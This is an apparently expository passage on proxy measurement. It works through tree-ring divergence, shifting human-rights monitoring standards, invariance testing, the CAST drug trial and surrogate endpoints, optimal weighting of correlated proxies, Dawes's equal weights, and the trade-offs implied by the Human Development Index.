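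Many northern records have been less reliable. In 1998 Keith Briffa and colleagues compared temperatures with tree-ring records from 314 cold sites across the Northern Hemisphere. From about the 1960s, the tree rings increasingly understated the warming, by more than one standard deviation in several large regions and by two in some. Most of these records still distinguished warm years from cool ones, but in other places that ability weakened too. In Alaska, the correlation between year-to-year changes in tree growth and in summer temperature fell from 0.62 for 1910–1969 to 0.31 for 1970–2002, according to the review *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests* (D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues, 2007).

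Researchers have proposed many causes. Warmer summers dry the soil, so water may now limit growth where cold used to. The Alaskan trees fit this explanation, since their growth began to follow rainfall as it stopped following temperature. Growth may also peak at some temperature and decline above it. At one site in the Yukon, in north-western Canada, trees grew best when temperatures averaged 12.4°C in July and 10.0°C in August, and summers since the 1960s have consistently been warmer than that. In Siberia, heavier winter snow may melt later and delay the growing season. Pollution and changes in cloud cover may also have reduced the sunlight reaching the ground, by an estimated 4–6% between 1961 and 1990.

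Errors in the thermometer readings or the statistical analysis could also contribute to the divergence. Scientists have published two corrected versions of the readings from the weather station nearest the Yukon site, and the divergence is considerably weaker when measured against one of them. D'Arrigo and colleagues concluded that no single cause was likely to explain every case.

The failure occurs mainly in northern forests, and many records don't show it, including one from Siberian pines in Mongolia that have grown strongly as the climate warmed. Even within one site, some trees have grown better in the recent warmth and others worse, perhaps because the slope or the depth to frozen ground differs.

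### How much of the divergence came from the analysis

Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree‐Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, sampled at least 50 trees at each of nine sites, from the far north of the continent to Utah and Colorado. They matched the average and spread of the density records to measured temperatures for 1893–1950, then checked the match for 1951–2020. When they followed the 1998 method, the temperatures estimated from the trees were more than 1°C below measured temperatures by 2020.

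They then changed the analysis one step at a time. Wood density changes as a tree ages, so researchers fit a curve to each tree's growth and remove it, which is called detrending. A badly chosen curve also removes some of the slow change due to warming. The 1998 study had also compared every tree with the average temperature for April to September, although trees in some places respond mainly to one or two of those months. The table shows the gap that opened between the trees and daily maximum temperatures over the 70 years.

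| Method | Five northern sites | Four southern sites |
|---|---|---|
| Older detrending, April–September | −1.49°C | −1.14°C |
| Newer detrending, April–September | −0.90°C | −0.38°C |
| Newer detrending, best months for each site | −0.33°C | −0.12°C |

When Kunz and colleagues pooled the northern trees and compared them with temperatures for the whole region, the gap shrank to −0.09°C.

An analyst who tries several methods and keeps the one that fits can make almost any proxy look sound. Kunz and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing the months from correlations between year-to-year changes. These changes contain no long-term trend, so choosing the months this way did not guarantee a better match in trend. But the correlations used the whole period up to 2020, including the years used to check the proxy. A stricter test would fix the detrending method and the months now, then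 compare the tree proxy with data from the next few decades.

Better detrending did not solve a problem at the southern sites. Density there rose in line with the long-term warming, but its year-to-year correlation with temperature weakened, and for the pooled southern trees the correlation was no longer statistically significant in the 1980s and 1990s. The differences between density and temperature increasingly followed a drought index. These trees are now a reasonable guide to the temperature trend but a poor guide to the temperature of a particular summer, the reverse of the invented example above.

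Results from Europe are mixed as well. Early work reported divergence at Torneträsk in northern Sweden. *Beyond maximum density*, a study of Scots pine, explains that later researchers traced it to the methods and that recent records from the region follow the warming. In the Swiss Alps, *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE* found that the density of larch wood lagged behind the warming from 2010, even though its overall correlation with temperature was 0.8. As of September 2025, a European research project on the problem still had no conclusive explanation, according to CORDIS's *Modelling non-stationary tree growth responses to global warming*.

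### What this means for earlier warm periods

Divergence matters most to people who want to compare recent warmth with the Middle Ages. Suppose density used to rise by one unit per degree, but calibrating on a period that includes the faulty decades gives a λ of 0.7. A medieval summer one unit above average was 1°C warmer than normal, but the researcher will estimate 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4°C. This makes past warmth look too great and recent warming too small. Many researchers avoid this by leaving the recent decades out of the calibration, but then they can't test the trees against the warmest years available.

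Tree rings may also have stopped tracking temperature during earlier warm periods, when there were no thermometers to reveal it. Edward Cook and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing eight northern sites with six further south, where divergence is weaker. The records from the two groups separated after about 1950, but had not separated by a comparable amount at any earlier time back to the medieval period. This suggests that the failure is recent, though the sites were few and the medieval part of the record rests on few trees.

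A more recent study, *2023 summer warmth unparalleled over the past 2,000 years* (Esper, Torbenson and Büntgen, 2024), combined thermometer readings with tree-ring estimates for Northern Hemisphere land outside the tropics. The summer of 2023 was 2.20°C warmer than the average for the years 1–1890 (Scimex, *The Northern Hemisphere summer of 2023 was the warmest in 2000 years*) and at least 0.5°C warmer than the warmest summer before industrial warming (Scientific American, *The Summer of 2023 Was the Hottest in 2,000 Years*). The 2023 figure comes from thermometers and the earlier ones from tree rings. If the tree-ring estimates for the warmest medieval summers were all 1°C too low, the 0.5°C margin would disappear, so the ranking depends on tree rings having tracked temperature accurately then. Cook's comparison is some evidence that they did.

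### When the people measuring become stricter

Tree rings failed as a proxy either because the trees changed or because analysts handled the rings badly. A proxy can also fail when the quantity and the evidence stay the same but the people judging the evidence change their standards.

Every year, the campaign group Amnesty International and the US State Department report on how governments treat their citizens. Political scientists use these reports to score each country for abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. The scores showed no improvement over 35 years, although democratic elections became more common and monitoring got better. Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that practices had improved but stricter reporting had hidden the improvement. His explanation, which Moore quotes in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, was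 that monitors had come to search more thoroughly and more widely, and to count more kinds of conduct as abusive.

His statistical model lets the standard drift. In a simplified version, θ is a government's respect for human rights and P is the probability that a report puts the country in the category "frequent abuse":

log(P / (1 − P)) = c − θ

The cut-off c measures how strict the monitors are, and it may differ from year to year. Suppose that θ and c both rise from 0 to 1 over thirty years. P is 50% at both the beginning and the end, so the scores are flat. They would also be flat if neither θ nor c had changed. The reports depend only on the difference between θ and c, so a researcher cannot use them to separate the effect of better behaviour from that of stricter monitoring, however many reports are collected.

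Fariss therefore added records of events such as genocides and other mass killings, and held their cut-off constant. Suppose the cut-off is −3. The log odds of a mass killing in any year are then −3 − θ, which gives a probability of 4.7% when θ is 0 and 1.8% when θ is 1. If the recorded rate falls from 4.7% to 1.8%, θ must have risen by 1, and since the report scores stayed flat, the monitors' standard must also have risen by 1. The argument for holding the cut-off constant is that a massacre is hard to overlook or redefine, and historians can add one to the record decades later, whereas an annual report from 1980 is not revised.

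Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that this gives great weight to rare mass killings and little to torture and political imprisonment, which are far more common. In their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, they produced a similar upward trend from five indicators of mass killing alone, and again after replacing the scores for lesser abuses with random numbers. When they gave all types of abuse equal influence, the improvement vanished, according to *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality*, a summary of their article.

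Replacing the report scores with random numbers shows that the trend comes from the event records, but not that the trend is wrong. If a model lets the standard for the reports drift freely, flat scores cannot be evidence against the event records, so the trend should survive when noise replaces the scores. The stronger part of the objection is that killing and torture may not reflect a single quantity. Suppose mass killings became rarer because there were fewer civil wars, while torture went on as before and the monitors never became stricter. The killings would still fall from 4.7% to 1.8% and the report scores would still be flat, so a researcher using the simplified model would again conclude that respect for rights had risen by 1.

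Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, defended his result and identified the same two disputes, over whether the standard has changed and whether mass killings belong to the same process of repression as other abuses. Moore's account, which is sympathetic to Fariss, shows why the second is hard to settle. He describes governments curbing the worst abuses under pressure while monitors turned to lesser ones that are equally illegal. A government that kills fewer people but tortures as many has improved in only one respect. Anyone using these figures would do well to analyze the two kinds of abuse separately, because the claim that mass killing has declined needs far fewer assumptions than the claim that respect for rights has improved.

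Rereading the old reports by today's standard would show whether readers had become stricter in classifying what the monitors wrote, but nobody can now recover the abuses that monitors in 1980 never looked for.

### Testing whether a measure works alike across groups and periods

Psychologists call a measure invariant if it relates to the hidden quantity in the same way for different groups, or for the same group at different times. They test for this in stages, because some comparisons require stricter forms of invariance than others.

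| Level | What must be the same | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which proxies respond to θ | The general pattern only |
| Metric | Also each proxy's λ | How θ relates to other things in each group |
| Scalar | Also each proxy's a | Average levels of θ |
| Strict | Also each proxy's error variance | The spread of the raw scores as well |

At each stage the researcher fits the measurement model twice, once letting the parameters differ across groups and once forcing them to be equal. If the second version fits much worse, at least one proxy works differently across groups. With a very large sample even trivial differences will be statistically significant, so their size matters more than the significance test.

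Suppose a survey measures contentment with three questions in 2000 and again in 2020. The first two have a λ of 1 and the third has a λ of 0.5. If average contentment rises by 0.4, the average answers should rise by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The actual changes are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1. The simplest explanation is that contentment rose by 0.4 and the third question's offset fell by 0.3, perhaps because a word in it changed meaning.

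But the same figures also fit a fall in contentment of 0.2. The answers should then have changed by −0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, so the third question is sound and the other two have each drifted up by 0.6. The test can show that the questions no longer move together, but not which of them drifted. Researchers usually trust the majority, which is reasonable if the questions drift independently but risky if their drifts share a cause, such as a general change in how frankly people answer. The test also misses drift if all three questions drift in proportion to their λ.

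The dispute over human rights is an example. Both sides can agree that the report scores and the killing records no longer move together. Fariss treats the killing records as a stable measure and infers that the reports drifted, while his critics doubt that the killing records are stable enough for this. Deciding between these views requires evidence from outside the model about how monitors worked in different decades.

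Educational testers use a related method called differential item functioning. They compare pupils from two groups who have the same total score and check whether both groups do equally well on each question. If 70% of British pupils and 50% of American pupils with the same total correctly answer an arithmetic problem about cricket, the problem probably also measures knowledge of cricket. Because the method matches pupils by total score, it will miss a fault that affects every question.

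### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and increased deaths

Invariance tests compare groups or periods as they were observed. A proxy can pass these tests and still mislead someone who intervenes, because the intervention may cause a change that never occurred in the data.

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was natural to expect that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to test whether three of them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, did so. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew this before the trial.

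The trial enrolled patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how doctors first gave every patient a drug openly to see whether it reduced the extra beats. Only if it did would they randomly assign the patient to the active drug or a placebo, with neither patient nor doctor knowing which. In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying.

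NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for those two drugs, after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4, causing roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. The moricizine trial continued until August 1991, when the organisers stopped it too because of excess deaths.

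Every patient in the comparison had responded to one of the drugs during the initial screening, so a failure to control the heartbeat does not explain the deaths. The final paper, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), reports that the excess deaths came from irregular heart rhythms and from shock after a further heart attack. Nonfatal events, such as fainting, heart failure and heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so counting only those would not have revealed the danger. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the deaths.

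### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy that a trial measures in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition, under which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion is that, among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they had. *Prentice Criteria*, in the Encyclopedia of Cancer, says that the only causal pathway from treatment to outcome must go through the surrogate.

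A small example shows what happens when there is a second pathway. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, let S be the surrogate, and let Y be the outcome, where higher is better. Suppose that

S = T + e

Y = 0.5S − 0.8T

where e varies between patients, averages zero and is independent of T because the trial assigns treatment at random. Treatment raises S by 1. Each unit of S raises Y by 0.5. But treatment also lowers Y directly by 0.8, so its total effect is

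0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3

This is the surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The correlation between S and Y does not reveal the problem. It is 1 within each arm of the trial, and if half the patients receive treatment and e has variance 1, it is still 0.73 in the trial as a whole.

Prentice's criteria do detect the problem. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets them out as a series of regressions. The first three check that the treatment affects the outcome, that it affects the surrogate, and that the surrogate predicts the outcome. All three hold in the example. The last regression predicts the outcome from the surrogate and the treatment together, and the coefficient on treatment should be zero. In the example it is −0.8.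 An untreated patient with e = 1 and a treated patient with e = 0 both have S = 1, but the untreated patient's outcome is 0.5 and the treated patient's is −0.3.

A treatment that affects the outcome Y only through the surrogate S can also do harm, if it raises S in patients who don't benefit from higher S and lowers it in those who do. Suppose that in half of all patients treatment raises S by 3, but each unit of S lowers Y by 0.2. In the other half treatment lowers S by 1, and each unit of S raises Y by 1. On average, treatment raises S by 1, and a unit of S raises Y by 0.4. Yet treatment lowers Y by 0.6 in the first half and by 1 in the second, an average loss of 0.8.

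The criterion is hard to use in practice. Checking it requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. A coefficient close to zero may just mean that the trial was too small to detect a direct effect. The trial also randomizes the treatment but not the surrogate, so patients in the two arms with the same S may differ in other ways, which can hide a direct effect or create the appearance of one. And a surrogate that passes for one drug may fail for the next, because the next drug may also affect the outcome through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate.

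### Checking a surrogate across several trials

Statisticians therefore also compare whole trials. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and the true outcome in each trial, then test how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. This differs from testing whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, as they did in the paradox example. Combining several short-term outcomes to predict a long-term effect is a separate problem.

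Suppose that five trials of similar drugs have given these results, with positive numbers meaning benefit:

| Trial | Effect on surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A straight line through these points accounts for 97% of the variation in the effects on the outcome. The statistician can also calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate in a new trial that would let her confidently predict any benefit. If she ignores the sampling error within each trial, this threshold is about 0.43, above which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome excludes zero.

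The sampling error can be large. If there is only one trial, a statistician may treat its centres as separate trials, but each may have very few patients. One trial of eye patients that Molenberghs uses had 190 people in 36 centres, with 2 to 18 in each, so the effects estimated from the smallest centres are almost entirely noise.

Even a large and precise set of trials covers only the kinds of treatment it included. Suppose a sixth drug works by a different mechanism and behaves like the one in the paradox, raising the surrogate by 1.0 and lowering the outcome by 0.3. Its effect on the surrogate is more than twice the threshold, and the line from the first five trials predicts a benefit of about 0.5. Adding its actual result to the other five reduces the share of variation that the line accounts for from 97% to 23%. The first five trials would support using the surrogate for another drug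 of the same type, but a drug with a new mechanism needs a trial that measures the outcome itself.

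## Weighting several proxies when their errors are known

Even a proxy that passes its tests contains error, but an analyst with several such proxies can combine them so that some of the errors cancel. How much cancels depends on the weights she chooses and on whether the errors are independent. We assume for now that she knows how large the errors are and how they correlate, since estimating this without observing θ is a separate problem. We also assume that she has put each proxy X on the scale of θ by computing (X − a)/λ, which divides its error variance by λ².

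### Independent errors

Suppose that two proxies have independent errors with variances v₁ and v₂. The analyst gives the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, so that the composite still rises by one when θ does. The composite's error variance is

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂

This is smallest when its derivative, 2wv₁ − 2(1 − w)v₂, equals zero, so w/(1 − w) = v₂/v₁. Each proxy's weight should therefore be proportional to 1/v, the inverse of its error variance, which statisticians call its precision. The same rule works for any number of proxies with independent errors, and the composite's error variance is one divided by the sum of their precisions.

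Proxies A, B and C have error variances of 0.5, 1 and 2, so their precisions are 2, 1 and 0.5. What the analyst knows about the population also counts. Before she takes any reading, she knows that θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and this prior knowledge works like a fourth reading of 0 with a precision of 1. The total precision is 4.5, and

estimate of θ = (2A + B + 0.5C) / 4.5, with variance 1/4.5 = 0.22

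For a person with A = 1.5, B = 0.5 and C = 3, the estimate is 1.11, while the plain average is 1.67. The estimate is lower partly because it gives little weight to C, the noisiest proxy, and partly because the prior pulls it towards the population mean. This pull is appropriate because unusually high readings tend to include upward errors.

| Method | Error variance | Correlation with θ | Variance after adding the prior |
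|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Plain average of A, B and C | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

*Interpretation of Regressions with Multiple Proxies* (Lubotsky and Wittenberg, 2001) points out that a plain average can also be worse than the best single proxy. With two independent errors, averaging helps only if the worse proxy has less than three times the error variance of the better one. C has four times the error variance of A, so the average of A and C has an error variance of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for A alone. With inverse-variance weights, any proxy with an independent error improves the estimate, because noisier proxies get less weight.

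### The limit set by shared error

Now suppose that n proxies all have error variance s², and that each pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

Adding proxies shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged. With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the average of ten proxies has an error variance of 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37, compared with 0.10 if their errors were independent. Averaging a hundred proxies with the same correlation lowers the variance only to 0.307, and adding more can't bring it below 0.30. Each error behaves like the sum of a part unique to that proxy, with variance 0.7, and a part shared by all the proxies, with variance 0.3. Averaging reduces only the first part.

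An analyst who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will also be overconfident. With ten proxies and normally distributed errors, her 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 69% of the time.

Looking for a different kind of proxy is therefore often better than looking for more of the same kind. Suppose the analyst with the ten proxies finds an eleventh whose error variance is also 1 but whose error is independent of theirs. Weighting it properly reduces the combined error variance from 0.37 to 0.27, a bigger improvement than ninety more of the original kind would give.

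### Why a worse proxy can deserve a negative weight

When errors correlate, the best weights depend on their covariance c as well as their variances. Lubotsky and Wittenberg give the formulas for two proxies:

w₁ = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

combined variance = (v₁v₂ − c²) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

Suppose two proxies have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors correlate at 0.75. The covariance is 0.75 × 1 × 2 = 1.5, so the first proxy's weight is 2.5/2 = 1.25 and the second's is −0.25. The combined error variance is 1.75/2 = 0.875, lower than the first proxy's variance of 1.

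Two outdoor thermometers, one in partial shade and one in the open, show how this can make sense. On an unusually sunny day both read too high, and the exposed one is off by more. If the shaded thermometer reads 20°C and the exposed one reads 22°C, the gap suggests that the sun is heating both, so the air is probably cooler than either reading. The exposed thermometer is useful mainly for estimating the shaded one's error, and the weights give 1.25 × 20 − 0.25 × 22 = 19.5°C.

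Physicists face this situation when they combine several experiments' measurements of one constant. They call the combination with the smallest variance the best linear unbiased estimate, or BLUE. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) explains that, with two readings, the estimate falls outside the range between them when the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For error variances of 1 and 4, that ratio is 0.5.

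| Correlation between errors | Weight on the worse proxy | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

When two proxies have error variances of 1 and 4, the calculated variance of their best weighted combination rises until the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, then falls. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that beyond this point the stated uncertainty depends strongly on the correlation. If an analyst believes the correlation is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, she will use weights of 1.57 and −0.57 and report a variance of 0.54. The true variance will be 1.62, which is worse than the variance of 1 she would get from the first proxy alone.

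Analysts who don't know a correlation often assume it is 1 because they think this is cautious. Valassi and Chierici (2013) show in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* that this assumption can be incautious, because when the assumed correlation is large and positive, raising it further lowers the reported error. In the last row of the table, two imperfect proxies appear to give a perfect measurement.

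Valassi and Chierici also object to ranking measurements by the absolute size of their weights, as physicists had done when combining measurements of the top quark's mass. In one of their examples, readings of 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8 have a correlation of 0.875. The best weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which give 98 ± 3.16. They then add an independent measurement of 103 ± 3.87, which gets a weight of 0.4. Judged by absolute weights, this third measurement contributes 25% if the physicist combines all three readings at once, but 40% if she first merges the correlated pair, although the final answer is the same. Some of the information comes from the correlation itself and can't be assigned to any single measurement.

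*On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) defends negative weights, arguing that methods designed to avoid them give less precise results. It also recommends judging an extra measurement by how much adding it improves on the most precise one alone. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, adding the second proxy lowers the standard error only from 1 to 0.94, and the weights of 1.25 and −0.25 do worse than the first proxy alone if the true correlation is below 0.65. Unless the analyst knows the correlation well, she should probably leave the second proxy out. Negative weights are also hard to defend when the composite scores people, because a pupil could lower her overall mark by doing better on one of the tests.

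### What the common recipes assume

Analysts who don't know the error variances usually take a plain average of the proxies. This is best if all the proxies have the same λ and error variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. Many researchers first standardise each proxy, dividing it by its standard deviation, so that its units don't determine its influence. In the reflective model, this also gives noisier proxies less weight, though still more than they should get.

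Principal component analysis finds the weights that maximise the composite's variance, subject to the squared weights summing to one. An analyst who uses the first component as a measure of θ assumes that θ is the main reason the proxies vary, but noise adds to their variance too. Millimet and Paloyo give an example with two proxies whose error variances are 0.5 and 4. The best weights are 0.62 and 0.08, but principal component analysis gives 0.26 to the better proxy and 0.97 to the worse one. Standardising the proxies first makes the weights 0.58 and 0.32 on the original scales, which still gives the worse proxy too much weight.

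Factor analysis is meant to separate the variation that proxies share from the variation particular to each. The resulting factor scores give more weight to the proxies with less variation of their own. If a single latent quantity accounts for everything the proxies share, these weights are the inverse-variance weights. If the proxies also share errors, factor analysis attributes part of the error to θ. Lubotsky and Wittenberg make the same criticism of principal components, which mix θ with whatever the errors have in common.

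Suppose a school has five mathematics tests, each with an error variance of 1. Two use plain figures and have independent errors. The other three are wordy, and 0.8 of the error variance in each comes from the pupil's reading skill. Every test correlates with mathematical ability at 0.71, but the wordy tests correlate with one another at 0.9, while all other pairs correlate at 0.5. The table gives each composite's error variance after its weights are rescaled to add up to one.

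| Recipe | A, B and C | Five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Average of standardised scores | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| First principal component, raw scores | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| First principal component, standardised scores | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Factor scores | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Best possible weights | 0.29 | 0.32 |

For A, B and C, the principal component of the raw scores gives the most weight to C, the worst proxy, and does no better than A alone. Factor scores do as well as possible. For the mathematics tests, factor scores are by far the worst, because the three wordy tests agree so closely that factor analysis treats what they share as the ability. It gives these tests 95% of the total weight, while the best weights would give them 37%. Principal components also gives them too much weight, but by less.

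Someone who only suspects that the wordy tests share an error can do better than any of these recipes. If she averages the three wordy tests, averages the two plain ones, and then averages the two results, the error variance is 0.34. She doesn't have to estimate any weights, only judge which proxies are likely to share errors.

### Dawes's evidence for equal weights

An analyst who has records of the outcome she wants to predict can also estimate the weights by regression, which finds the weights that best predict the outcome in those records. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) called such models "proper" and compared them with "improper" ones, whose weights are equal, random or chosen by intuition. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of his comparisons. The regression figures are cross-validated, which means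 that the weights were tested on different cases from those used to estimate them.

| Prediction | Average human judge | Equal weights | Regression | Cases per predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient is neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 78 |
| First-year grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 9 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 9 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 37 |

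Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat regression in all but the first row. Regression does worse with few cases because it fits chance patterns, which makes its weights unstable. Dawes concluded that regression needs at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor to beat equal weights. The results broadly fit this rule. Regression won easily with 861 patients and 11 predictors, and lost narrowly with 90 students and 10 predictors. In the last row, the weights came from half the students, or about 18 per predictor, which is close to his threshold.

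Even random weights worked quite well. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan generated 10,000 sets of weights for each problem, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative. On average, these models predicted about as well as models built to imitate the judges, and usually better than the judges themselves. Dawes attributed this to what he called a flat maximum, meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same results. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variances, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. If they correlate at 0.5, as many proxies for the same quantity do, the two composites correlate at 0.93.

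Equal weights still depend on expert knowledge, because somebody has to choose the predictors and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought that experts were good at this and bad at combining the predictors. He cites a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and recorded several features of each. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. The predictors also need to be standardised before they are added, since adding an examination score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would leave the grades with almost no influence.

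These studies tested predictions of observable outcomes, so they are weaker evidence about measuring a hidden quantity, where a shared error can go unnoticed because there is no outcome to check against. The flat maximum also doesn't apply when some of the best weights are negative. But an analyst with a few dozen cases and several reasonable proxies will probably lose little by weighting them equally, if she first groups those likely to share an error. Using a composite in a regression to explain something else raises further problems of bias, which good weights don't necessarily solve.

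### When weights express trade-offs

So far we have assumed that the proxies are reflective. In a formative composite, the weights are part of the quantity's definition. Market prices largely provide the weights for household wealth. A quantity such as human development has no such prices, so somebody has to decide how many dollars of income are worth a year of life.

We cannot make this decision with a statistical recipe. Suppose that income and schooling correlate at 0.8 across a group of countries, while life expectancy correlates with neither. The first principal component would give life expectancy a weight of zero, however important it is. Millimet and Paloyo point out that when an index defines the quantity, no true value exists apart from the index, so a different set of weights measures a different thing. The weights should then be judged by whether the definition makes sense.

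Equal weights in a formative composite are therefore a decision about values. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them. The answers were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. All sides accepted the resulting bullet, which had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury. The exact weights mattered less than they might have because all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on the relevant measures. Discarding such options first often makes it easier to agree on the rest.

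The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries, is a well-known formative composite. As UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain, each component becomes an index between fixed lower and upper limits. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years. Education combines the years of schooling that adults have had with the years that children can expect. Income per person runs from $100 to $75,000 on a logarithmic scale, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer country. The final index is the geometric mean of the three, the cube root of their product. For Benin in 2023 it was

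(0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

The weights look equal, but the trade-offs they imply vary greatly between countries. Let L be life expectancy and y be income per person. An extra year of life raises the logarithm of the health index by about 1/(L − 20), and an extra dollar raises the logarithm of the income index by about 1/[y × ln(y/100)]. The income that would make up for losing a year of life is therefore about

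y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

In Benin, where life expectancy was 60.8 years and income was $3,806, this comes to about $340 a person. In an imaginary country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000, it is about $6,200. Above $75,000, extra income no longer counts, so it could not make up for a lost year.

In 2010 UNDP switched the Human Development Index from an ordinary average to a geometric mean, so that success in one area would no longer fully make up for failure in another. The switch reduced the value placed on life in all but eight of 169 countries. Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's research department, criticised the new index in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). He calculated that it implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.51 a person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe could have raised its score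 with a policy that cut average life expectancy by a year, provided that income rose by 52 cents a person. The value is this low when a country's income is barely above the lower limit, where the logarithm in the formula is close to zero. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion added that the implied value of extra schooling was many times its economic return.

Francisco Rodríguez defended the index, arguing that the trade-offs were irrelevant and that it was wrong even to calculate them. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, which makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because anyone who uses the index to judge a change that raises income and shortens lives relies on a trade-off between them, even if nobody has written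 it down. This doesn't establish the right trade-off. Ravallion accepted that richer people can afford to spend more on living longer, and he left open how far a measure of development should reflect that. In a 2011 post on the World Bank's blog, he asked UNDP to argue openly that growth was the overriding need in countries such as Zimbabwe, if it believed that.

Sensible trade-offs do not guarantee a sensible index, however. Ravallion proposed an alternative to the Human Development Index's formula. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that his formula makes more reasonable trade-offs but ranks countries less plausibly. It traces each index's fault to a particular assumption and shows how to build an index with neither fault. The designer of a formative composite should calculate both the trade-offs and the rankings that her formula implies, and revise it if she can't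 defend them.

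## Estimating proxy errors when the true value is never observed

To find the best weights, an analyst needs the size of each proxy's error, but she can only observe how much each proxy varies and how the proxies move together. With enough proxies and the right assumptions, she can work out how large the errors are from that alone.

### Why two proxies are not enough

Suppose an analyst has many readings of proxies A and B from the running example. She finds that A has variance 1.5, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. She doesn't know that θ has variance 1, A's error has variance 0.5, and B's error has variance 1. Each row below fits her data exactly.

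| Variance of θ | Scale (λ) of B | Error variance of A | Error variance of B | Covariance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If B responds less strongly to θ than A does (λ = 0.8), A is by far the better proxy. If B responds more strongly (λ = 1.25), B is better, because its error variance on the scale of θ is 0.75/1.25² = 0.48. If A and B share errors, both have larger error variances than these estimates suggest.

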